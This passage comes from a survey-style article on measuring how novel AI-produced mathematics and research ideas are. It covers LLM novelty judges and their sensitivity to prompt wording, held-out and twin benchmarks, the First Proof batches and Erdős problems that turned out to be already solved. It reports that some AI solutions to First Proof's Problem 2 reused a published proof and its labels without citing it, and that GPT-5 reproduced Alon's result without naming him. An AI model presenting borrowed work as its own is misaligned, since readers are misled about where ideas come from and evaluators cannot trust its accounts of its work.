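| Embedding density around the paper | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| Word overlap (AutoResearchClaw) | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| LLM comparison of separate claims (NovaScore) | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| LLM verdict after a literature search (AI Scientist) | 70% | 73% | 50% |
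| LLM rating with retrieved papers (RAG-Novelty) | 28% | 26% | 24% |

The embedding systems catch surface repetition almost perfectly but often miss ideas that are scattered over several papers. Liu and Zhai found a similar result in 197 real cases in which an ICLR reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-distance score in only 25% of cases, because the score changes only if the added work becomes the closest. The named work was typically the eighth closest, so a system that looked at the nearest 20 papers could have caught over half the cases.

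OpenNovelty, which has a language model write an assessment and cite evidence for it, did much better on scattered claims. In a test on 100 papers from two fields, it traced 76–78% of papers to the scattered claims and made no false matches on 99 unaltered controls. The inserted claims were paraphrases, so this test was still easier than spotting a disguised method, and a system could pass it but miss the connection between computer cables and handshakes.

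### Language models as judges

A tester might want to replace the experts with an LLM judge. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026) mainly studies how much such a judge's verdict depends on how a researcher sets it up. Sternlicht and colleagues chose 154 top-rated ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers had mostly praised their originality and never disputed it. In one setup they paired each paper with a poorly rated one whose reviewers had disputed its originality, and in another with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in a single attempt. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models then either judged one idea at a time or picked the more novel of two.

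The researchers changed one feature of the setup at a time. In one prompt, they told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In another, they asked which idea was novel without mentioning the reviewers. On the pairs with machine-written ideas, this change in wording shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Undecided verdicts counted as wrong, which may explain part of the accuracy gap. On pairs of human ideas, the same change shifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by 21, so a judge that looks stable on one set of ideas may be unstable on another.

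The usual remedies helped little. Showing the judge five related abstracts raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Reducing the models' reasoning effort never lowered accuracy by more than 7 points and sometimes raised it. In one case, a judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel. After it saw papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts, though those papers didn't show that anyone had combined them.

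The accuracy figures have the problem Liu and Zhai identified, because the "novel" papers also had the highest overall ratings and the others the lowest. The instability doesn't depend on those labels, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. The judge models finished training before the ICLR submission deadline, so newer models may be more consistent, but a tester would have to check this with several prompts on the kind of problems in the test.

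*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' written assessments of novelty with those of human reviewers for 1,684 papers, and concludes that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. The models saw only what each paper's introduction claimed was new, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model can find earlier work. One of the measures compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments. If reviewers praise three aspects of a paper and criticise one, a model that also praises three and criticises one gets full marks on that measure, even if it picks different aspects.

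### Checking a theorem against a formal library

*Lean* is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and *Mathlib* is its main library of mathematics. It's tempting to call a theorem new if Mathlib doesn't contain it. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a more careful check called AViD. It works in five stages:

1. A language model translates the theorem into Lean.
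2. Lean's automatic commands try to prove it. If one succeeds, the theorem counts as trivial.
3. AViD searches Mathlib. If the theorem is there, AViD can compare the two proofs.
4. If it isn't, AViD searches two indexes of theorems from papers and books, with about 9.2 million and 8.1 million statements. It ignores work later than the paper in question, and an LLM judge classifies the matches.
5. If there is still no match, AViD reports a new statement.

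The second stage catches theorems that nobody has bothered to add to a library. For example, Porto had a language model write an "original" theorem about even numbers, and one of the automatic commands proved it. The fourth stage is for theorems that mathematicians may have known for a century but that are missing from Mathlib, because most published mathematics has never been translated into Lean.

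Porto tested this on papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv because the results were already known. Twelve of the 26 withdrawal notices named the earlier work. Porto searched both indexes for all twelve works by name and found none, so AViD could not have recognised these papers as duplicates, however good its measure of similarity. Most of the earlier works predate arXiv, which opened in 1991, and one was a result that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. Finding such a result may take a specialist who remembers it.

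Translation also adds errors. AViD translated seven of ten papers into Lean code that ran without errors, but Porto judged only four of the translations faithful. During development, one translation defined a special class of numbers in a way that included every number. Lean accepted it because it checks whether a proof follows from its definitions, not whether the definitions mean what the paper's author intended.

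To compare proofs, AViD uses the *Jaccard distance* between the sets of earlier results on which they rely:

distance = 1 − (results used in both proofs) ÷ (results used in either proof)

Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, which gives a distance of 1 − 5/18 ≈ 0.72. But Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, which rest on different ideas, had a distance of only 0.5. Both translations had cited Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Porto therefore says that the measure compares formalizations, not ideas. The test on real papers, where AViD translated only the statements, did not use this measure.

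### Mathematicians on the unit distance disproof

Experts often judge novelty only after someone has solved a problem. Referees for First Proof, the project with unpublished research problems, noticed afterward that some AI solutions closely followed published proofs. A more detailed record exists for the *unit distance problem*, in which Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

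Erdős's best construction was a square grid. Each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1. Using numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways gives more pairs at distance 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of such pairs among n points stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε > 0.

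Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each commented on it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the proof's parts to earlier work. The grid consists of the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), which explains why 25 is a sum of two squares in more than one way. The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems in which a prime can have many more factors. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite sequences of suitable systems, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had proved a stronger result than the proof needs about controlling how primes factor in them. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used an argument similar to the one that produces the unit distances, but for a different purpose.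 Coding theorists had used such sequences of number systems to arrange points in spaces of many dimensions.

Alon and colleagues say the new part is mainly the use of number systems of ever higher *degree* (roughly, the number of independent directions in the system) for this problem in the plane, with two lemmas that make it work. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, and the model's proof reverses this by fixing the set of primes and enlarging the system. Shankar notes that number theorists in some fields are used to this reversal, but sequences of number systems of growing degree are much less common.

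The nine broadly agree on where the ideas came from but differ on how much credit the combination deserves. Bloom, who also chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős, calls it a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid and says it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Shankar sees "original ingenious ideas" in it. Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had been asked to look for one and given similar time. She adds that without the AI's proof they would have had no particular reason to try.

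Gowers proposes measuring what was missing by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is something like 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. This resembles the conditional complexity described earlier, with an expert in place of the computer. His first hint, to look for a counterexample, takes only one bit to write down but is worth more because most mathematicians, including Gowers, expected the conjecture to be true. A later hint, from Sawin, is to let the degree grow while the primes stay bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and shorter than for Guth and Katz's work on a related problem, which introduced several surprising ideas. He calls this speculation and says he lacks the background in number theory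 for a detailed assessment.

All nine gave these opinions after reading the solution, when its steps are bound to look more natural. This is less of a problem with Tsimerman's evidence, because he had looked for a counterexample himself. He had tried number systems of bounded degree and thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin gives a reason why others might have stopped there too. The most obvious generalisation of the grid gives the same bound in every fixed number system, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that a larger one would help. So at least one expert had the central idea and set it aside, which a search of published work could not have revealed.

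## Building tests the solver cannot have seen

When testers can't search the training data, they usually choose *held-out items*, which the solver could not have seen before the test because of their secrecy, date or construction. The solver may still be familiar with the method, as with the handshake question about 25 diplomats. The table lists the main ways to make held-out items and what each one does not rule out.

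| What the tester does | What this rules out | What can still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Uses problems that appeared after training ended | Copies of the new text | An older problem with the same solution |
| Keeps the items secret | Copies of the items | Similar public problems and their methods |
| Changes the numbers, names or wording | An exact copy of the new version | The method, usually on purpose |
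| Takes items from little-known sources | Nothing for certain | Everything, though copies are probably rarer |
| Invents a set of rules | Practice with those rules | The kind of puzzle and the ideas behind it |
| Removes material from the solver's training | Whatever the tester removes | Whatever the tester misses |

Only the last approach can guarantee any method distance. It is also the only one that changes the solver and not the item.

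### Recent problems

The simplest rule is to use problems that appeared after the model's training ended. LemmaBench and arXivMath, two benchmarks of research mathematics, take their problems from recent arXiv papers. According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), the risk of contamination is a stated reason for this choice in both cases.

The tester needs to know when the last stage of the model's training ended, which developers don't always publish. Any problem that appeared after the model's release is safe, but the model may have been trained on one from the months before. Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner (2025) note in *EEFSUVA* that GPT-5 came out after the 2025 IMO, so its score on those problems may be contaminated.

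A model that can search the web can also find a problem or its solution during the test. *PACE* (2026) describes a benchmark with 51 proof tasks from 24 published papers in applied mathematics. The solver may retrieve only papers with a confirmed release date before the task's cutoff. This stops it from looking up a later proof, but it may still remember one from its training data.

A newly written problem can be nearly identical to an old one. In February 2025, a day after the competition, some small language models solved a quarter to a half of the problems on that year's first AIME paper. One surprised observer used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-searching agent, to look for similar problems, and it found the paper's first problem on Quora, a question-and-answer site.

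That problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 has to divide 56. It is at least 17, so it can only be 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49. The answer is 70.

The match doesn't prove that any model had trained on the Quora page. A model may not have needed the page, because subtracting a multiple of the divisor is a standard step in number theory. The problem's date therefore didn't guarantee surface distance or method distance.

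### Secret and rewritten items

Secrecy is more reliable than a date because the tester controls it, but it is hard to maintain. The tester has to send each item to the model, and a commercial provider may keep the text. Some providers offer *zero data retention*, an agreement not to store it. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the items or repeating the test. *RIMO* (Chen, Qin and Shu, 2025) makes this objection to a mathematics competition for AI models that hides its test set.

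In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) suggest a compromise in which a benchmark's makers publish some items, keep the rest private, regularly compare models' scores on the two parts, and retire the benchmark when necessary. A higher score on the public part would suggest that exposure to it had helped.

Another option is to rewrite public items, which takes less work than inventing new ones. To make marking easier, Chen and colleagues rewrote 335 IMO problems so that each had a single whole number as its answer. They deliberately kept the logical core of each problem. In one problem, the entry in row i and column j of an n × n table is ij/(n + 1), rounded down. The entries add up to n²(n − 1)/4 exactly when n + 1 is prime. In the rewritten version, the solver must find the smallest non-prime n for which the entries have this sum. A solver who remembers the old solution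 only has to try a few small numbers.

The published answer is 4, because 5 is prime and 4 is not. But n = 1 also works. The table's only entry is 1/2, which rounds down to 0, and 1² × 0/4 is also 0. Since 1 is not prime, the answer should be 1, and a solver who reasons correctly would be marked wrong. Rewritten items therefore need their answers checked again, even when the original solution is sound.

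### Twin benchmarks

A *twin benchmark* is a new set of items that matches an old public set as closely as possible. If the match is good, a solver who has seen neither set should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the public set is a sign of exposure to it.

In 2024, the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 grade-school math problems designed to match GSM8K, without using language models. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. With small test sets, a gap of 8 points could be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both sets and each has 100 problems, the gap will fall within about 11 points in either direction 95% of the time. With 1,200 problems in each set, that range shrinks to about 3 points.

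Haimes and colleagues developed stricter checks that a twin matches its original. They called their twins *retro-holdouts*, because they made them after the original had become public. Their case study was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false beliefs. They recommend basing each new question on a randomly drawn original question, and they also avoided language models for the writing. The twin had to pass four checks:

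- *Difficulty.* Models from before TruthfulQA's release should do equally well on both sets. Three such models differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, within the margins of error.
- *Meaning.* The embeddings of the new questions should be about as similar to one another as those of the old ones. The researchers used random regroupings to check whether chance could explain the difference.
- *Recognition by a model.* They trained BERT, a small language model, to tell new questions from old ones. It was right 53.7% of the time on questions left out of its training, while guessing would give 50%.
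- *Recognition by people.* Participants studied ten labelled questions from each set, then tried to pick the new question out of three. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%.

Passing these checks means only that they found no clear difference. The difficulty check matters most but is the least precise, with margins of up to 8 points. It also depends on old, weak models, which Haimes and colleagues had to help by giving them example questions and letting them choose several answers. The twin covers only part of TruthfulQA because the benchmark's makers selected the harder questions using a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available.

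Haimes and colleagues tested twenty models, and some scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The excess was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. The order was reversed in an earlier study of how often the same models could fill in a missing answer option word for word. GPT-3.5 did so 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 7B 15%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support using recall to measure how much a score is inflated.

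Later work found that the gap varies by benchmark. In the VeRA experiment, for example, scores fell on fresh versions of AIME problems but not of GSM8K problems. As with ConStat, though, a small gap doesn't show that the methods are new to the solver.

A twin also becomes less reliable once it appears online, because later models may have trained on it. Parts of the TruthfulQA twin were on the web by January 2024, so Haimes and colleagues endorse its use only for models whose training ended before then.

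### Little-known sources

EEFSUVA is a collection of 39 problems, mostly from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. A few come from the mathematician Vladimir Arnold's works. Khatibi and colleagues searched for contests that few websites cover and used only problems with a numerical answer. They often found just one or two such problems in a contest. With two attempts per problem, GPT-5 Thinking solved 14 of the 39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none. Both had scored at least 90% on a Brown University contest.

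These scores don't show that obscurity made the problems new. The olympiad problems were five to forty years old, and Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge that the training data could have included them. They also chose problems that need an extra, unusual step, so difficulty could explain the low scores. A fairer comparison would match each obscure problem with a famous one that human contestants find equally hard.

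The models' working is more informative than their scores. In one problem, there are n boxes, and box i starts with i coins. On each turn, the player chooses k + 1 boxes, removes at least half the coins from k of them, and adds i coins to the remaining one, where i is that box's number. The game ends when a box is empty, and the task is to find the smallest n for which the game can go on forever. In its working, Gemini gave a formula that it attributed to the official IMO shortlist, and began to treat its own analysis as doubtful because it didn't match the formula. Khatibi and colleagues think Gemini was relying on a similar problem from its training.

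Gemini's final answer for k = 1 was three boxes, but two are enough. The player can go from (1, 2) to (2, 1), then alternate between (1, 3) and (2, 1) forever. The model may have invented the shortlist result, so its working doesn't prove exposure. Either way, the error shows how a supposed memory of a similar problem can mislead a solver.

### Invented rules

A tester can also invent rules that the solver has to learn during the test. The best-known example is ARC, now called ARC-AGI, which Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling every closed shape with one colour. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since the tasks have different rules, remembering the answer to one doesn't give the answer to another.

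But a solver can still practise the type of task. In December 2024, the ARC Prize organisation announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on tasks that were not public. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks, so its training had covered the format and many rules of the same general kind. The organisation has since released harder editions.

An invented rule can also disguise familiar mathematics. Suppose a test defines a ⊕ b as a + b + ab and asks for 1 ⊕ 2 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 4. A solver can apply the definition three times and get 5, then 23, then 119. But 1 + (a ⊕ b) = (1 + a)(1 + b), so the answer is also 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 − 1. Anyone who has practised factorising can find this shortcut, even though the symbol is new. To measure method distance, the tester would still have to find out which earlier problems use the same idea.

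### First Proof

First Proof, which a group of mathematicians started in early 2026, combines secret problems with expert marking. Contributors take the problems from their own research and have solved them but not published the solutions. Referees can therefore compare the models' answers with an existing proof, which they couldn't do for unsolved problems.

Batch 1, in February 2026, was an informal trial. The organisers published ten problems, gave everyone a week to work on them and then released the solutions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician outside the project, told Scientific American that the problems could not be in any model's training data. The organisers had tested the best public models before publication, and those models proved two of the ten.

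Participants ran their own systems in the first batch, so the organisers couldn't check how much people had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that, for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. It also describes an exchange between the company's model and ChatGPT to verify and format the proofs. The problems were therefore new, but the test conditions were not standardised.

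Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter test. They asked for problems that need an unusual insight and whose proof is at most eight pages long and has never been online. Contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless it had zero data retention. Before the test, contributors also wrote a statement about what was new in their argument, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was.

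The organisers then used models to screen the candidates. Contributors spent up to 30 minutes per problem trying versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to make sure that neither a standard approach nor a nearby published proof would solve it. They dropped two candidates as a result. In one case, a model immediately reduced the problem to a published result. In the other, a model found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the contributor withdrew the problem.

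None of the screening models solved any of the ten problems that remained. The organisers didn't screen with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest available model, because it didn't offer zero data retention. They had to choose between a stronger check for novelty and keeping the problems secret.

They ran four systems themselves, allowing 24 hours for the ten problems and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more models many times and check the results. Thirty mathematicians marked the 39 anonymous solutions, with two or three marking each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

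Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The harness ProofCouncil passed on six, and a server failure prevented it from submitting an answer to another that its main model solved. The contributors' statements make it possible to compare the results with what was supposed to be new or difficult about each problem. These are six of the ten:

| Problem | What was new or difficult, according to the contributors | Passing solutions |
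|---|---|---|
| 2: Möbius bands | Adapting a published proof to a different kind of map | 3 of 4 |
| 3: Weighted sums of random numbers | Noticing a link to an old conjecture | 1 of 4 |
| 4: Maps between four-dimensional boxes | A new way to tell two similar problems apart | 0 of 4 |
| 5: A randomly moving curve | Classical methods did not seem to apply | 1 of 4 |
| 7: A space built from diagrams of arcs | A completely new definition, with easy consequences | 4 of 4 |
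| 10: Operator algebras | Adapting a published proof about groups | 0 of 4 |

Problem 7 resembles a test with invented rules. The contributors created the definition for their research, so no model could have practised with it. They proved a first property in about an hour, spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger one, and then quickly found a counterexample to it. All four systems also found counterexamples, including one system that passed no other problem.

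Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz. Giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends makes a Möbius band. Schwartz had proved in a 2025 paper that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced smooth paper with triangles that a map may stretch and squeeze, and asked for a proof that √3 is again the limit. No result in his paper applied directly, so a solver would have to invent a proof or recognise that the paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

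Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his solution to manage this fairly quickly, but thought the student might need years without it. The original problem had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it on and off for about four.

Three systems passed, all by translating his proof. Two reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper. The third cited it only as background for another part of the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted some of this work would face a charge of plagiarism.

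One of the two solutions that had copied the labels also contained something new. Its second half had to show that ratios just above √3 are possible, and the six-triangle construction it used surprised the referees. A single novelty score would hide the difference between the solution's two halves.

For Problem 10, by contrast, a published proof was not enough. The contributor had already proved a similar theorem about groups, but adapting the argument to operator algebras required difficult technical work. Two systems had a workable overall strategy, but the referees found that neither had proved the central steps. Adapting a proof to a new setting can itself add method distance. A tester who checked only for a related proof would miss this and rate Problems 2 and 10 as about equally familiar.

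In Problem 3, the contributors considered their link to the old conjecture the main new idea, but no system noticed that link. ProofCouncil passed with a different argument, which covered another set of cases, including some that the referees considered new. A correct solution therefore doesn't show that the solver had the idea the problem was supposed to test.

Problem 5 concerns a curve that moves at random and gets an extra push wherever it touches zero. The question was whether the curve can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors believed the push was too irregular for classical methods and spent four to five weeks on a proof by other means. ProofCouncil used a known lemma to control the effect of the push, after which a classical method worked. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, and its intermediate result was stronger than the contributors'.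 This use of known components impressed the specialists.

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes another case, in which a system succeeded with a strategy that the problem's contributors had thought of but considered too tedious to carry out. The approach therefore required patience rather than a new idea from their point of view.

Batch 3 followed in October 2026, with ten more unpublished problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks, so that a system could do better by leaving a problem out than by giving a wrong answer. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct from 0.5. The five systems did very differently:

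| System | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3, with five problems left out |
| Humanize | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra among other models, cost $1,888 to run, while testing GPT-6 Astra directly cost $36. Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

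ProofCouncil, GPT-6 Astra and MerLean could search the web during the test. They couldn't find the contributors' unpublished proofs, but they could find related papers, so their exposure included much of the literature. The marks for attribution are important because a missing citation makes the source of a method harder to trace, though it doesn't prove that the system copied the method. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and in seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better than before.

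These problems are no longer held out, because First Proof published them with their solutions on 14 October. Later testers must ensure that a solver neither trained on the answers nor looked them up. *Continual Graph Memory*, for example, reports testing another system on the same ten problems without web access. First Proof plans a new batch for January 2027.

A familiar method can solve a problem the solver has never seen, even when specialists wrote the problem and models screened it. Tao describes First Proof as a test on "genuinely novel mathematics", and Nature reported that the Batch 2 problems did not appear in the training data. Both descriptions fit the problem statements and the contributors' solutions, but the main argument for Problem 2 had been in print since 2025. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise argue that controlled testing does not solve contamination, though it does solve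 the other common problems with evidence about AI mathematics, such as unreported failures and hidden human help.

A tester can reduce this problem by asking each contributor to name the closest published proof and say what it lacks. The referees can then check whether a solution supplies the missing part or takes a different approach. The Batch 2 statements came close to doing this. Without Schwartz's statement, the three solutions to Problem 2 would have looked much more original.

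### Changing what the solver knows

A tester can remove a method from the solver's training instead of looking for an item whose method is already unfamiliar. Keysers and colleagues did this on a small scale when they kept certain combinations of words out of the training set. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a much more extreme version, the "AlphaZero Test", which he first described in a lecture in January 2025. Gamburd (2026) explains it in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

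In Sarnak's test, a mathematical prover gets no outside data or theory. The tester gives it a conjecture of Ramanujan's, in Ramanujan's own form, and asks whether it is true. The conjecture starts from the product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

When multiplied out, this begins x − 24x² + 252x³. The number in front of xⁿ is called τ(n), so τ(2) = −24 and τ(3) = 252. Ramanujan conjectured in 1916 that for every prime p, τ(p), ignoring its sign, is at most 2p^(11/2). This limit is about 90.5 for p = 2 and about 842 for p = 3.

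Anyone with patience can check these first cases, but the proof, which Pierre Deligne completed in 1974, used a large body of abstract geometry that mathematicians had developed over decades. Sarnak predicts that a prover without such theories would fail to prove this theorem and most others whose known proofs depend on them. If he is wrong, he says, mathematicians could end up knowing that important statements are true without understanding why.

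*Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes a similar idea, a future "AlphaMath" trained only on the standard axioms of set theory and the rules of inference. In the conditional complexity H(s|t) described earlier, t is everything the solver has seen. For AlphaMath, t would contain almost nothing, so the prover would have to supply nearly the whole solution s.

This would guarantee far more method distance than a secret problem does, but the result would be hard to interpret. People don't prove such theorems from the axioms alone, so failure would be weak evidence that a solver reasons poorly with the theories it has. Success could also be partly due to the developers, who might know Deligne's proof and design the prover in a way that favours it. And the test requires a specially built prover, so it can't measure how novel a problem is to an existing commercial model.

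A milder version would train a language model only on text from before a chosen date, then give it a problem that mathematicians solved later. The tester would have to remove reprints with modern introductions, which can reveal later results. The chosen date would also determine how far the solution is from what the model has read. By 1969, Deligne had shown that Ramanujan's conjecture would follow from a set of conjectures by André Weil. A model trained on text up to 1973 could have read that argument and would need only the last part of the proof. A model trained on text up to 1916 would also have to find the connection and develop the geometry.

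## Using unsolved problems and searching the literature afterwards

Unsolved problems are attractive as test items because a solver can't recall a solution that nobody has found. The tester doesn't have to keep the problems secret or know when a model's training ended, but does have to know that they are unsolved. A list of open problems can't establish this, because it records only that its maintainers don't know of a solution.

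The best evidence on how far to trust such lists comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed hundreds of questions in them. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones mathematicians had solved and which they had forgotten. By the end of October 2025, Bloom's Erdős Problems website listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them as open.

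### Solutions that nobody had noticed

In a chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke say that "open" on this website means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. They gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten problems (in one case, to the second of two parts) and notable partial results on ten others.

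People announcing a result can easily confuse finding an existing solution with solving the problem. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". As eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, the solutions were already in the literature, and Weil's post has since disappeared.

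The old papers were hard to find. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. The solution to Problem 515 is in a 1984 paper about a broader class of functions, which mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to Problem 1043 is in a brief remark between two theorems of a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind that remark is in an earlier paper in German. Even the mathematician who reviewed the 1961 paper for a standard database missed the remark.

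In another case, the literature contained everything except the last step. Part of Problem 750 is to find a special kind of infinite network in which every group of m points includes nearly m/2 with no links between them. A 1982 paper had constructed networks in which one can leave out a small fraction ε of any m points and divide the rest into two sides, with no links within either side. The larger side contains at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is nearly m/2. GPT-5 found the paper and supplied this step without being asked.

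A solution that mathematicians have overlooked may still be in a model's training data. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it gave an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they later showed that the bound was exact. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned Alon, but when they described the question to GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation, it named his paper.

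### Google DeepMind's count of new solutions

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 Erdős problems that the website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many answers survived each check:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
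| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The other 50 correct answers relied on an unintended reading of the problem, which often made it trivial.

Accounts of the study differ on how many of the 13 solutions were new. The proofs were still correct, but the number fell as people found more of the literature. It was once nine. The first public version, in late January 2026, counts five solutions as new and eight as already in print. A revision in early February counts four as new and nine as already in print, and no longer lists Problem 935 as partly new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) also gives four new solutions.

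The first version sorts the 13 as follows:

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, with an earlier one found afterwards | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Existing solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Problem 397 shows how a journal search can miss an earlier solution. Write C(2n, n) for the number of ways to choose n people from 2n, so that C(4, 2) = 6 and C(6, 3) = 20. Erdős asked whether products of different numbers of this kind agree only finitely often. They agree infinitely often, as in

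C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50).

This holds because C(100, 50) is 3.96 times C(98, 49), and both 6 × 924 and 20 × 70 × 3.96 equal 5,544. The same pattern works for every whole number a ≥ 2, with n equal to a, 2a + 2 and 8a² + 8a + 1 on the left and a + 1, 2a and 8a² + 8a + 2 on the right. Aletheia found a simple counterexample to Erdős's suggestion, and GPT-5.2 Pro later did too, working with Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO.

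Some solutions that remained new were also close to known work. Problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem about how often points can lie on curves. Aletheia used that theorem but got the exponents wrong and cited a 1992 version that the researchers couldn't find.

Aletheia needed only an elementary construction for Problem 654. The problem is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in pairs symmetric about the crossing. A point on one line is equally far from both members of each pair on the other line, so no point has more than about 3n/4 different distances. The distances from the crossing are powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other, so no four points lie on a circle.

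Feng and colleagues think that none of the five solutions is substantial enough for a research paper by itself, and that some are no harder than graduate exercises. They think it highly plausible that people found even the apparently new solutions years ago but never published them. According to Scientific American, the record has gaps because a solution to an obscure Erdős problem is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and other mathematicians rarely cite it.

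### How to search after a solution appears

The literature search took Feng and colleagues longer than any other step, including checking the proofs. Ideally, the searcher is someone other than the person announcing the result, who has a reason to stop early. The cases above suggest this procedure:

1. Settle what the problem means, because a search for the wrong statement finds the wrong papers. In Problem 75, the website had copied Erdős accurately, but his own wording was flawed.
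2. Start from the paper that posed the problem and follow the papers that cite it. The website's problem numbers are no help with older work, since they date only from 2024.
3. Rephrase the result. The earlier paper may prove something more general, use another field's vocabulary or be in another language.
4. Look beyond journals, in competition archives, theses and online discussions.
5. Search for the main steps of the solution as well as the statement, since another paper may use the same argument for a different purpose.
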